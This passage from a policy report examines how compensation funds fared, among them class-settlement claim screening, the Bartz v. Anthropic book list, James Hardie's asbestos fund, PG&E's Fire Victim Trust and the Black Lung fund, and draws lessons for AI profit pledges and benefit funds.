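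The court gave people three more weeks to claim, and Angeion advertised more, partly through a legal influencer on TikTok. That brought in 274,000 more claims, of which Angeion flagged more than 220,000. It then required everyone to confirm their payment choice with a code sent by text message and stopped accepting confirmation by email. The work raised the expected cost of administration from $484,119 to about $545,000. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) set that amount as the maximum.

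Approved claimants received $156.09 each, according to Claim Depot's *Payments Issued in CLEAR Privacy $27.5M Settlement*. About $19.4 million remained after fees and costs, so roughly 124,000 people shared it. Administration cost about $4.40 per person.

Other funds had even higher rejection rates. The rates below leave out the attempts that Angeion blocked at the start.

| Settlement | Fund | Claims received | Judged valid | Rejected |
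|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters (2024) | $27.5 million | 709,785 | 125,000–150,000 | about 80% |
| Evenflo booster seats (2026) | $3.5 million | 733,298 | 75,785 | 90% |
| Grande Cosmetics (2024) | $6 million | over 6.5 million | about 110,000 | 98% |

The Grande Cosmetics figures come from a Reuters article cited by the National Law Review. In the Evenflo case, parents said the company had misled them about the safety of a child's car seat. On February 2, 2026, their lawyers told the judge that about 239,606 claims had been "submitted and verified" while the administrator was still examining many others (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Final Approval*, 2026). Many claims showed between 2 and 15 signs of fraud. Three weeks later, only 75,785 claims counted as valid, according to *Evenflo Settlement Payments* (Levine, 2026), published on a website that tracks settlements.

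The administrator denied 94 percent of the online claims from people who were not in its records. It generally accepted a claim with fewer than three signs of fraud. Levine lists common signs, such as several claims from one internet address, a disposable email account or an implausible household. These signs are cheap to check but can also flag honest claimants. For example, a family of four at one address may well have bought two car seats.

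Nobody with influence over such a fund has much reason to look for honest claimants it has wrongly rejected. The company has already paid and gets nothing back, and every rejection increases the payments to the remaining claimants. The rejection rates therefore measure the share of claims that looked false to the administrator, which may be somewhat higher than the share that were false.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and its list of books

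The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* used a closed list. Authors had sued Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright class settlement in history. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave it final approval on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The money compensates copyright owners for past copying, so the settlement is not an AI benefit fund.

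The list started from catalog data for the downloaded files. Each book needed an ISBN or ASIN, the identifiers publishers and Amazon use, so that its US copyright registration could be found. The owner had to have registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The resulting list had 482,460 works, and the court ruled that only those works were covered.

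The registration rule had a legal basis, since owners who registered in time can seek statutory damages, which usually start at $750 per work, without proving how much they lost. A registration made within five years of publication is also evidence that the copyright is valid. The list could therefore be compiled largely from existing records, without asking half a million owners to prove their claims.

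The settlement left out many books. A judge had earlier found that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates, so the number of excluded titles is unclear, but the settlement excluded every book that had not been registered in time. Federal employees could not claim either. Several Italian publishers asked the court to expand the class or the list of covered works. One author complained that the list counted each registration as a single work even when it covered several books, according to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026).

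The court overruled all these objections and held that people outside the class had no right to object. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) pointed out that the most substantial objections came from those people. Martínez-Olguín answered that they had lost nothing, because they can still sue Anthropic themselves. That is true, but the right is worth little to most of them. An author who never registered a book generally cannot seek statutory damages for it and would have to prove an actual loss, which might be a few dollars.

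The settlement worked very well for the books on the list. The administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organizations and commercial databases, and sent notices that reached potential owners of 99.5 percent of the works. By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 percent. Writer Beware, a site that warns authors about scams, reports in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that participation in class settlements averages below 10 percent by some estimates.

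The list was only part of the reason for this high rate. The payment was about $3,000 per work, enough to justify an evening of paperwork. The rate is also calculated by book rather than by person, so a publisher with thousands of titles could raise it considerably. Still, the notices failed to inform some people. A writer in Mexico who reads Spanish could not understand the notice and heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. The judge allowed her to opt out late.

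A closed list also limits false claims. Each book has one share of the money, so someone who falsely claims a book will usually face a competing claim from its real author or publisher. The 8.7 percent of works that nobody had claimed are more exposed to false claims.

The author and publisher of a book divide its share. For most non-educational books, they can accept a default split of half each, and otherwise their contract decides. If they disagree and the administrator can't settle the dispute, a court-appointed special master makes a decision that nobody can appeal. Two objectors argued that this process shut out authors' agents and that the special master would favor publishers. The judge replied that she had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest.

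The class's lawyers had agreed to ask for no more than 25 percent of the fund. They first requested 20 percent, then lowered the request to 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded $101.6 million, about 6.8 percent, which was 3.75 times the value of their hours at their usual rates. The difference between the final request and the award equals about $195 for each claimed work. She also withheld a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed. Lawyers for asbestos claimants typically take a quarter, and the lawyers in the Thomson Reuters case received a quarter of the fund.

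After fees and expenses, about $1.38 billion is left, or roughly $3,100 for each claimed work before interest. Anthropic was due to pay $300 million in October 2025, another $300 million after final approval, $450 million by September 25, 2026, and the last $450 million by September 25, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* (2026). The administrator expects to spend about $15 million, or 1 percent of the fund.

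### The trade-off between open and closed funds

Letting anyone file a claim reaches eligible people who would be missing from a list, but it also attracts false claims. The Evenflo settlement gives a rough measure of this trade-off because it combined both approaches. Customers in the company's records could file with one click, and anyone else could also file. The known customers filed 34,731 of the 75,785 valid claims. Accepting claims only from them would have excluded the other 41,054, more than half of the total. To find those claims, the administrator had to reject 657,513 others, about 16 for each one it accepted from outside the records. Some of the accepted claims may also have been false, since a claim could pass with two signs of fraud.

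Opening a fund to everyone leaves out many eligible people. Only about 0.3 percent of the 40 million Californians in the Thomson Reuters class received anything. The rest never heard of the settlement, did not claim or were rejected. The same could happen to an AI benefit fund that asked people to apply for small payments, so a payment to all citizens would work better from a list that the government already keeps. People missing from that list would need a way to apply, and the fund could afford to check their claims individually if there were few of them and the payments were large.

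## James Hardie: a company underfunds its victims' fund and is made to share its cash flow

A fund that starts with too little money will run short even if it checks claims carefully. In 2001 James Hardie, the Australian building-products company, left a foundation for its asbestos victims with A$293 million and announced that this would cover every legitimate claim. Three years later a public inquiry put the liabilities at A$1.5 billion or more. Since 2007 the company has owed a new fund a yearly payment that depends on the company's cash flow.

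### The separation

James Hardie made asbestos products until 1987 and accounted for about 70 percent of the asbestos used in Australia. By 2000 its growth was mainly in the United States, where management feared that asbestos liabilities would make it harder to raise capital or buy other companies with shares. A proposed accounting standard would also have required the group to publish an estimate of its future asbestos claims. These motives appear in Jackson's *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Medical Research and Compensation Foundation* (2004), the report of a barrister appointed by New South Wales to investigate.

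Two subsidiaries, later renamed Amaca and Amaba, carried most of the liabilities. Amaca had been the group's main operating company in Australia, but in 1998 it sold its plant, trademarks and business to other companies in the group. It kept its land and lent money to the group. In February 2001 James Hardie handed both subsidiaries to the new Medical Research and Compensation Foundation.

Management first proposed passing on only the subsidiaries' net assets of A$214 million. The board asked for more, so the company promised further payments over time, and in return the subsidiaries gave up any claims against it. This raised the stated total to A$293 million, of which only about a sixth was money in hand. The next day the company told the stock exchange that the foundation had "sufficient funds to meet all legitimate compensation claims". It released the news with its quarterly results,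 partly so that the results would draw attention away from it.

### An estimate made for the funder

James Hardie commissioned the estimate behind this announcement from Trowbridge, an actuarial firm that had worked for it since 1996. Trowbridge estimated that claims would cost A$286 million over the next 20 years, slightly less than the foundation's assets, and A$323 million over 50 years, which was more than the foundation had.

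The company's own cash-flow model still showed a surplus because it assumed the foundation would earn 11.7 percent a year on its investments for 50 years. Over that period, A$100 grows to about A$25,300 at 11.7 percent, but only to about A$2,900 at 7 percent, the rate Trowbridge used to convert future claims into today's money. Jackson concluded that the company had picked the higher rate simply to produce a surplus and had not followed up warnings from independent experts.

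The estimate also left out the claims data for April to December 2000, when the number and cost of claims had risen. James Hardie's general counsel, Peter Shafron, testified that the actuaries had said they did not need the data. One of the actuaries, David Minty, testified that he had asked for it and that the company had told him to use the older figures. On either account, the company had the newer data, and the foundation's incoming directors did not know that the estimate left it out. Jackson found that Trowbridge had fallen below professional standards by letting those directors rely on the estimate without warning them.

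The company had also tried to influence an earlier Trowbridge report, from June 2000. Shafron asked the actuaries to remove a draft's description of an estimate up to 50 percent higher as "plausible". He also asked them to soften a test of how much the total would rise if claims grew faster than ordinary inflation, but they refused. When the foundation's prospective directors asked to see the report, James Hardie would not provide it.

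After the separation, Trowbridge worked for the foundation, so we can compare the same firm's estimates for two clients. The last column puts them on a common basis by counting only mesothelioma claims payable after March 2003 and using a 5 percent discount rate throughout.

| Estimate | Client | Total liability | Mesothelioma only, common basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | James Hardie | A$294 million | A$264 million |
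| February 2001 | James Hardie | A$286 million (20 years) | A$333 million |
| August 2001 | Foundation | A$574 million | A$593 million |
| October 2002 | Foundation | A$752 million | A$762 million |
| September 2003 | Foundation | A$1,090 million | A$970 million |

On the common basis, the estimate rose by 78 percent within six months after the client changed. Trowbridge said that including the missing nine months of data would have raised its February figure from A$355 million to A$486 million at a 6 percent discount rate. By that account, the missing data explains just over half of the increase in total liabilities by August.

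But A$486 million was still less than a third of what Jackson thought the claims would cost. An honest estimate in 2001 would probably also have been far too low, as Manville's forecasts were. The more basic mistake was to give the foundation a fixed sum. A fund that holds exactly the actuaries' central estimate, their middle forecast, has at best an even chance of paying everyone, and a worse one if its investments do badly in the early years. Jackson accepted A$1.5 billion as a minimum central estimate, but thought a fund with no further source of money would need much more, perhaps A$2.24 billion.

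The foundation spent about A$50 million a year on claims. Jackson expected the money to run out in the first half of 2007, six years into a plan meant to last fifty.

### The parent company moves abroad

In October 2001 a new Dutch company, James Hardie Industries NV, replaced the Australian parent at the top of the group. A judge in New South Wales had to approve the change and asked whether the old parent could still meet any asbestos liabilities. The company's lawyers replied that the Dutch company held partly paid shares in the old parent, so the old parent could demand about A$1.9 billion of unpaid share capital if it needed the money.

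In March 2003 the two companies canceled those shares without announcing it publicly. They then gave the old parent, with net assets of about A$20 million, to a new foundation. The original foundation had been asking for more money since 2001. James Hardie had offered it at most A$18 million, and only if it took over the old parent.

Jackson criticized the company harshly but found few legal grounds for making it pay. He was not satisfied that Amaca had sold its business in 1998 for less than fair value, and found that the parent had no legal obligation to give the foundation more. Under ordinary company law, a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's debts merely because it owns the subsidiary. The victims had a valid claim against Amaca, but the profits were in other companies.

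Political pressure led James Hardie to offer compensation that the law had not forced it to pay. *In the shadow of the corporate veil* (Australian Parliamentary Library, 2004) reports that federal and state governments were considering legislation to reach the group's overseas assets, and that construction unions in Victoria had banned its materials. In July 2004, during the inquiry, the company accepted that the foundation was underfunded and offered to pay future claims.

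### The court findings against the directors

Australia's corporate regulator sued the directors and senior executives in February 2007. Six months before the separation, the board had been warned that management could not make a strong case that the money would be enough in every scenario, according to Mondaq's *High Court rules on liability of company directors*. In 2009 a trial judge found that the directors had breached their duties. An appeal court then cleared the non-executive directors because it was not satisfied that the board had approved the draft announcement.

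The High Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Meredith Hellicar & Ors* (2012) reversed that decision and held that seven non-executive directors had each breached their duties by approving the announcement. The court also ruled against Shafron, who had played a large part in designing the separation, as Mondaq's *James Hardie's High Court appeals* explains. The chief executive, Peter Macdonald, had already been fined A$350,000 and banned from managing companies for 15 years.

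These cases concerned a misleading announcement. No court held the directors liable for giving the foundation too little, so a company that underfunded a trust and kept quiet about it might have faced no penalty.

### A fund with a claim on future cash

The replacement, the Asbestos Injuries Compensation Fund (AICF), operates under an agreement that James Hardie and the New South Wales government signed in November 2006. The fund took over Amaca, Amaba and the old parent. James Hardie appoints three of its five directors and the state government appoints two.

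An Australian subsidiary of James Hardie makes the yearly payment. In outline, it owes the smaller of two amounts:

- 35 percent of the group's free cash flow in the previous financial year
- the expected cost of three years of claims, plus running costs, minus the fund's net assets

The agreement defines free cash flow as cash from operations, before spending on new plants. The group's operations produced US$147.2 million in the year to March 2011, so the ceiling was US$51.5 million. The company paid that amount in July 2011, but the fund was paying claimants much more than that each year.

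The 35 percent ceiling is much higher on cash from operations than it would be on net income. In the year to March 2026, James Hardie had net income of $104 million, according to its annual results, and cash from operations of $590 million, according to Quartr's *James Hardie Industries (JHX) Proxy filing summary* (2026). The ceiling would be about $36 million on net income, but it is about $207 million on cash from operations, or A$295 million if one Australian dollar buys 70 US cents.

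*Valuation of Asbestos-Related Disease Liabilities of former James Hardie entities* (Donlevy and Ng, 2026) puts three years of expected claims at A$504 million. If the fund had A$250 million in net assets, the company would owe the remaining A$254 million, plus running costs. If the fund had A$150 million, the shortfall would be A$354 million, but the ceiling would limit the company's payment to A$295 million. The rest would carry over, since lower assets increase the amount due the following year.

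Donlevy and Ng work for the accounting firm KPMG, which the fund hires to update the forecast every year. They estimated the total liability at A$1,351 million in March 2026, down from A$1,472 million a year earlier. The fund received 298 mesothelioma claims in the year, compared with 403 the year before and a forecast of 378. It paid out A$153 million after insurance recoveries, 14 percent less than expected.

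The actuaries nevertheless raised some of their assumptions, which added A$31 million to the total. This suggests they were not simply trying to please the company. The company also cannot easily withhold data from them, because the fund holds the claims records. They are still not fully independent, because James Hardie appoints most of the fund's board.

Like Trowbridge, they give a central estimate with no safety margin, and their scenarios run from A$1,095 million to A$1,994 million. A central estimate is much less dangerous here because James Hardie must keep paying. If claims exceed the forecast, the next year's calculation includes the higher cost.

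The estimates assume that the fund pays every claim in full. Direct mesothelioma claims from people in their seventies averaged about A$511,000 in 2025–26. The Manville trust paid $10,000 for the same disease in 2002, although the trust was rarely a victim's only source of compensation.

### When the company earns little

The ceiling protects James Hardie from payments it cannot afford, but it reduces the fund's income when the company is in trouble. In the year to March 2009 the group's operations used more cash than they produced, so it owed the fund nothing the following year, although people with mesothelioma still needed payment. In April 2009 the directors warned that the fund could run short of money within two years.

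The New South Wales government agreed in 2010 to lend the fund up to A$320 million, half of it provided by the federal government. In 2014 the fund again expected a shortage and proposed to pay victims in installments. The state changed the terms of the loan so that the fund could keep paying lump sums. Future payments from James Hardie were to repay the loans, but taxpayers took on the risk that the company might never recover.

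The same could happen today. If cash from operations fell to $100 million, the ceiling on the company's payment would be $35 million, or about A$50 million at the same exchange rate. The fund expects to pay about A$180 million in the coming year, so it would need A$130 million from its reserves or loans. A fund that held the full three-year amount could last nearly three years without any payment from the company. But the formula does not guarantee that reserve, because several weak years in a row would use it up.

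James Hardie's other decisions also affect the ceiling. Its net interest cost rose from $37.8 million in the June quarter of 2025 to $61.5 million a year later, according to the company's quarterly report. Interest reduces cash from operations, so each extra $100 million of interest lowers the ceiling by up to $35 million, before any tax savings.

According to James Hardie's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026), the agreement restricts dividends, share dealings and reorganizations that would leave the company unable to meet its payments or weaken the fund's position as a creditor, with exemptions that include arm's-length deals. The company may end the agreement if certain tax conditions go unmet for more than 12 months, unless it caused the problem. The fund does not cover people exposed outside Australia, although former James Hardie subsidiaries exported asbestos products to other countries.

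### Profit pledges need reach and an independent forecast

A pledge to give away future profits, such as the Windfall Clause, works only if it legally binds whichever company earns them. If an AI company signed such a pledge through one subsidiary, it could later move its models, customers and staff to another, at fair prices and for legitimate business reasons. The first subsidiary would keep the promise but have no profits to share. To prevent this, the pledge would have to bind the parent, its successors and any company that took over the business, wherever they were based, and give someone outside the corporate group the right to sue.

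The fund would also need its own forecast of what beneficiaries will be owed, made by experts the company does not hire, using data the company has not selected. Even a good forecast will be wrong, so the company's obligation has to change when the forecast is revised. The AICF largely has these features, but only because governments and unions threatened the company after the first fund failed. An AI company making a voluntary pledge would have much less reason to accept them.

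## The Fire Victim Trust: a fund paid half in the wrongdoer's own shares

Survivors of wildfires caused by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, depended for years on the company's share price, whereas James Hardie's victims depend on that company's cash flow. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, ten weeks after its equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed at least 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The plan that ended the bankruptcy moved PG&E's liability for that fire and others in 2015 and 2017 to the Fire Victim Trust. The trust opened on July 1, 2020, with a promise of $13.5 billion, half in cash and half in PG&E shares.

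PG&E also settled with insurers and public agencies, but only the fire victims had to take part of their compensation in shares, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fire victims approve power giant's bankruptcy plan* (2020). They became major owners of the company that had harmed them, as did the Manville claimants, whose trust received 80 percent of its funder's shares.

### The vote on the plan

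PG&E needed two-thirds of the victims who voted to support its plan, and it had to get the plan approved by June 30, 2020, to join a state insurance fund for future wildfires. Victims voted from April 1 to May 15, while key details of the deal were still unsettled, the public broadcaster KQED reported. Several lawyers who represented thousands of victims urged their clients to vote yes. Three members of the official committee representing victims resigned in protest over the shares.

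The main dispute concerned Mikal Watts, a Texas lawyer who had helped negotiate the deal and represented about 16,000 of the 70,000 victims, more than any other lawyer. Apollo Global Management and Centerbridge Partners, two of the Wall Street investment firms negotiating over PG&E's future, had partly funded his line of credit. Watts told his clients about the loan at meetings in December 2019 and gave them a video of one meeting. He disclosed the loan in writing only after KQED reported on it in mid-April, when voting was under way, according to KQED's *Fire Survivor Vote on Huge PG&E Settlement Can Stand, Says Judge* (2020).

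Watts called the loan an ordinary credit line for all his firm's cases. He said the two firms had no say over his decisions and no right to his fees, and that 13 lawyers for victims had backed the settlement unanimously. But he told Claims Journal that people from the two firms had introduced him to the main negotiators for PG&E's bondholders and shareholders. Even if the firms had no control over him, the loan gave him a reason to stay on good terms with investors whose interests conflicted with his clients'.

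Will Abrams, a fire survivor, asked Judge Dennis Montali to disqualify the votes that Watts had solicited. Montali refused in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Order Denying Motion to Designate Votes* (2020) because he found that Watts had broken no bankruptcy rule, that disqualification would silence the survivors, and that the State Bar could deal with any breach of professional ethics.

Disqualifying the votes would probably not have changed the result, since more than 85 percent of voters approved the plan. Even if all 16,000 of Watts's clients voted yes, the plan would still have had two-thirds approval without them, as long as at least about 29,000 people voted. This doesn't show whether the victims received good advice, because other lawyers recommended the same deal.

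Challenges also failed after Montali approved the plan in June 2020. In *Theresa McDonald v. PG&E Corporation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to consider undoing the plan because the victim who appealed had not obtained an order to pause it and the parties had already carried it out. Abrams then sued without a lawyer, claiming that PG&E had won approval by defrauding voters. Montali dismissed that case in *Abrams v. PG&E Corporation* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, 2025). Victims who discovered a problem after the vote therefore had almost no way to reopen the deal.

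### Selling 478 million shares

The trust received 477 million shares on its first day and about 750,000 more in August 2020, under a clause that protected its stake from dilution by new share issues. It had no right to more shares if the price fell. The shares had to sell for an average of about $14.13 to raise the promised $6.75 billion. On the first day they were worth $9.03 each, or $4.31 billion in total, according to the trust's audited accounts (Fire Victim Trust, 2023). The fund therefore began $2.4 billion short of the promised value, although PG&E had handed over every share it owed.

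Before selling any shares, the trustee had to consult a financial adviser and get the consent of the trust's oversight committee, whose nine unpaid members were mostly victims' lawyers. The trust's rules also exempted the trustee from any duty to diversify, as lawyers for the Fire Victim Trust (2021) told the US securities regulator. The trust could invest its other money only in very safe securities, mainly those of the US government. At the end of 2021, 57 percent of its assets were in PG&E shares.

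Uncertainty over taxes delayed the trust's first sale of shares. If the shares rose after July 2020, the trust might have owed tax on the gain. PG&E had asked the tax authorities to treat the trust as a "grantor trust", whose income is taxed as the company's. The authorities agreed in January 2021, on condition that the trust exchange its shares with PG&E for the same number of new ones immediately before each sale. The bankruptcy court and a California regulator then had to approve the exchange, and did so in April and May. The gain eventually reached about $2.9 billion, so a tax of 21 percent, for example, would have cost victims about $600 million.

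The trust first sold shares on January 31, 2022, nineteen months after it opened. Taxes explained only part of the delay. In the summer of 2021, when the shares were trading at around $10, the first trustee, retired judge John Trotter, would not disclose his target price, according to the consumer group United Policyholders.

The Fire Victim Trust told the securities regulator the exact prices of its December 2022 and July 2023 sales (Fire Victim Trust, 2022, 2023). The other prices below are calculated from the proceeds it announced.

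| Sale | Shares | Price per share | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and April 2022 | 100 million | about $12.00 | $1.20 billion |
| October 2022 (two sales) | 70 million | about $14.20 | $1.00 billion |
| December 2022 | 60 million | $15.14 | $0.91 billion |
| January 2023 | 60 million | $15.26 | $0.92 billion |
| April 2023 | 60 million | $16.11 | $0.97 billion |
| July 2023 | 60 million | $17.56 | $1.05 billion |
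| December 2023 | 67.7 million | about $17.70 | $1.20 billion |
| Total | 477.7 million | about $15.20 | $7.24 billion |

The shares brought in about $500 million more than the promised $6.75 billion, but up to three and a half years late. Discounted at 5 percent a year, the proceeds were worth about $6.4 billion in July 2020, slightly less than promised.

The trust made at least two of these sales as block trades with Morgan Stanley, which was also one of its paid investment advisers. In a block trade, a bank usually buys the shares and resells them, so it profits from a low purchase price. There is no evidence that the trust sold too cheaply, and it had a second paid adviser, Houlihan Lokey. But a fund could easily avoid this conflict by keeping the two roles separate.

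### What the share price meant for one victim

By October 31, 2026, the trust had awarded $19.57 billion to 66,530 people and paid $13.96 billion, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2026). The average award was about $294,000. Each $1 difference in the average share price changed the payment percentage by about 2.4 points, or $7,300 on a $300,000 award.

| Average sale price | Payment percentage | Paid on a $300,000 award |
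|---|---|---|
| $0 (the shares become worthless) | 34% | $103,000 |
| $9.03 (price on the first day) | 56% | $169,000 |
| $14.13 (price needed to keep the promise) | 69% | $206,000 |
| about $15.20 (actual average) | 71.25% | $213,750 |
| $17.56 (price in July 2023) | 77% | $231,000 |

These estimates hold the trust's other income and costs constant. They show that the shares were not the main reason victims received less than their full awards. Even if the shares had been worth the promised amount from the start, the trust's $13.5 billion would have covered only about 69 percent of the $19.57 billion in awards.

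The shares exposed victims to a large risk that they had no good reason to take. The price rose by about two-thirds between the trust's first day and its average sale, but nobody could have counted on that in 2020. Another fire as large as the Camp Fire could have wiped out much of the value before the first sale. The Dixie Fire, for which PG&E later paid hundreds of millions of dollars, started in July 2021. A large investor can balance such a risk with other holdings, but many of these victims had lost their homes and were waiting for the money to rebuild.

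### Overhead in the first years

In May 2021, KQED's *Survivors Stuck in Limbo as PG&E Fire Victim Trust Pays Out* reported that overhead had cost $51 million in 2020, while victims had received $7 million. The $51 million combined $38.7 million of the trust's own expenses from July to December with $12.7 million that PG&E had provided earlier to set up the claims process. Trotter charged $1,500 an hour, and Cathy Yanni, the claims administrator, charged $1,250. At a hearing in April 2020, before the trust opened, Montali asked why he shouldn't see a risk of large payments "without any kind of control over what happens", but he approved the start-up money after victims' lawyers urged him to.

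The oversight committee called KQED's figure of almost 90 percent for overhead "untrue and misleading as stated", since 90 percent of the trust's funds would be more than $10 billion. KQED (2021) replied that it had always meant 90 percent of the money spent. The committee's objection to the wording was fair, because the original article said that the trust had spent nearly 90 percent "of its funds". The committee also objected that the figures were five months old. By early May 2021, payments had reached $195 million, but most families had still received nothing.

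A new claims process has to hire staff and build its systems before it can pay anyone, so the first year was bound to look bad, and the next two years are a fairer test.

| Year | Overhead | Paid to victims | Overhead for each $100 paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $51 million | $7 million | about $730 |
| 2021 | $93 million | $1.69 billion | $5.50 |
| 2022 | $96 million | $4.25 billion | $2.30 |

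In 2021 and 2022 combined, about 97 percent of the trust's spending went to victims, before they paid their own lawyers. That is slightly better than the 95 percent that RAND found for the large asbestos trusts in 2008. Trotter had hoped to keep costs close to 1 percent of the fund, though he said earlier processes he had overseen cost 2 to 4 percent. By the end of 2022, overhead had reached $241 million, or 1.8 percent of $13.5 billion.

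The trustee's pay attracted the most criticism but was a small part of the trust's overhead. The accounts show that the trustee received $1.5 million a year in 2021 and 2022, which the trust's lawyers described as a flat monthly fee that did not depend on the share price. That would equal 1,000 hours a year at $1,500 an hour. Investment advisers cost $4.6 million in 2021, when the trust sold no shares, and $3.4 million in 2022. BrownGreer, the firm that processed the claims, received $62.9 million in 2021, two-thirds of that year's overhead, for about 500,000 hours of work.

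Gerald Singleton, a lawyer for 6,500 victims who sat on the oversight committee's budget subcommittee, told KQED that the costs were reasonable. He had also urged his clients to accept the plan. As with the asbestos trusts, the lawyers who had recommended the plan helped supervise its results.

Payments were slow at first because claims were arriving faster than the trust could decide them, and the trustee was reluctant to pay out much before he knew the total. At the start of 2022 only 36 percent of claim questionnaires had received a decision. Neither overhead nor the unsold shares explain most of the delay, since at the end of 2021 the trust held about $4.3 billion in cash and Treasury bills, more than twice what it had paid out by then.

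### From 30 percent to 71.25 percent

The trust started by paying 30 percent of each approved award, which turned out to be roughly what it could have afforded from cash alone. In February 2022, soon after the first share sale, *Increased Pro Rata Payment Percentage* (Fire Victim Trust, 2022) announced a rise to 45 percent, with extra payments to everyone who had already received 30 percent. Four more sales raised $2.82 billion, which allowed the trust to increase the percentage to 60 in January 2023, according to *Trustee Announcement of Pro Rata Increase* (Yanni, 2023). Yanni had by then succeeded Trotter as trustee. The last sale allowed a rise to 66 percent in April 2024 (Fire Victim Trust, 2024). The percentage reached 70 in October 2024 and a final 71.25 in October 2026.

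Each time the trust raised its payment percentage, it topped up earlier payments, so everyone with an approved claim was due the same final percentage. The Manville trust paid later claimants less than earlier ones. The Fire Victim Trust had an easier task because the fires were over and it did not have to provide for people who would discover their losses decades later.

The trust's caution still hurt people who needed money quickly. A family that accepted a $300,000 award in 2021 received $90,000 at first and had to wait until October 2026 for the last of a further $123,750. Some victims gave up. Mary Wallace, who had warned the court that the shares would slow payments, was living in an uninsulated shed in 2021 and told KQED that she had abandoned her claim.

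### Owning part of the company that caused the fires

The trust initially held about 24 percent of PG&E. If a regulator had fined the company $1 billion and its market value had fallen by the same amount, the trust would have lost about $240 million, or roughly $3,700 on a $300,000 award. Victims therefore had a financial reason to want regulators to treat the company leniently.

The shares also weakened victims' interest in making PG&E pay them more. If the company had paid another $1 billion into the trust, the trust's shares would have lost about $240 million in value. California assemblyman James Gallagher did propose a bill to ensure that the trust was fully funded, but a committee reduced it to a review, according to In These Times' *After Getting Burned By Wall Street, California Fire Victims Fight*.

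Victims of the earlier fires also helped pay for later ones. By the end of 2023, PG&E had paid $1.14 billion over three fires that started in 2020, 2021 and 2022, while the trust held its shares. Insurance and customers' bills may have covered some of this, but up to a quarter of whatever shareholders paid fell on people PG&E had already harmed.

The record does not show that the trust went easy on PG&E. In early 2021 it sued the company's former directors and officers, and in 2022 it settled for $117 million, as Fortune (2022) reported. The money went to federal agencies that had helped fight the fires, so the trust did not have to pay most of their claims. The trust also recovered money from Davey Tree, a tree-services company. But these suits are weak evidence about the conflict, because neither sought money from PG&E itself, which the bankruptcy plan had already released from the victims'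 claims.

Votes at shareholder meetings would be better evidence. The trust had agreed to cast any votes above 9.9 percent of all shares in the same proportions as other shareholders, except on matters directly related to safety or the environment. The rule sensibly limited the trust's power over ordinary business while letting victims press for safer power lines. There seems to be no public record of whether they ever did. The trust also paid a law firm about $650,000 over two years to monitor the state commission that regulates PG&E, but its accounts do not show whether the trust argued for tougher or more lenient treatment of the company.

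Owning the shares did not silence the victims, many of whom continued to criticize PG&E and the trust in court and in the press. The conflict was also temporary, because the trust had to sell its shares to pay claims and had none left after three and a half years. A permanent public fund of AI company shares would not have to sell them, so its conflict would last.

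## The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund: paying benefits from a tax on a shrinking industry

A fund that doesn't depend on one company's shares or cash flow can still depend on the fortunes of an industry. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays American coal miners disabled by dust in their lungs when no employer can pay. Since April 1978 its income has come mainly from a federal tax on each ton of coal. The tax has rarely covered the fund's costs, and loans from the US Treasury have made up the difference.

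### Who pays a disabled miner

The government at first paid these benefits out of general taxation. Congress then made coal companies responsible for claims filed after 1973, and the last company to employ a miner now generally has to pay. The fund pays if that company no longer exists or does not pay. It also covers miners who left the industry before 1970, according to *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, a Congressional Research Service report by Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023).

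A miner qualifies if he is totally disabled and coal work substantially contributed to the disability. In 2026 the benefit was $9,523 a year for a person with no dependents and up to $19,045 for a family, plus treatment for the lung disease, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). The law ties these amounts to a federal pay grade. The fund has no payment percentage, and its debts do not reduce what a miner receives.

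Unlike an asbestos trust, the program gives employers a strong motive to contest weak claims. An employer can submit its own medical evidence and appeal, and 40 percent of approved claims went to appeal. The fund pays the miner during the appeal.

Congress intended the fund to be a backstop, but it now supports more people than coal companies do. In fiscal year 2025, the fund paid 8,939 miners and survivors, while companies paid 6,767, according to the Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

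### Why the tax fell short

The fund began with costs from earlier generations of coal production. It had to repay the Treasury for benefits paid since 1974 and pay benefits to miners who had stopped working years before the tax existed. By 1982, about 174,000 people were receiving benefits under the program.

Congress first set the tax at 50 cents a ton for coal from underground mines and 25 cents for coal from surface mines. Both rates doubled in 1982 and rose to $1.10 and 55 cents in 1986. They have never gone higher, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since then and benefits rise with federal pay. During the 1977 debates, Congress considered a rate that would fully finance the fund and that the Labor Department could adjust as needed, but it chose fixed rates.

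Congress also tightened eligibility for new claims in 1981. Among other changes, it ended the presumption that coal dust had caused the lung disease of disabled miners who had worked for at least 15 years but had clear X-rays. The Affordable Care Act restored that presumption in 2010 and made it easier for miners' survivors to keep receiving benefits. The 2010 changes added to the fund's costs but explain little of its debt. The fund already owed $10.4 billion in 2008, and the number of people receiving benefits fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025.

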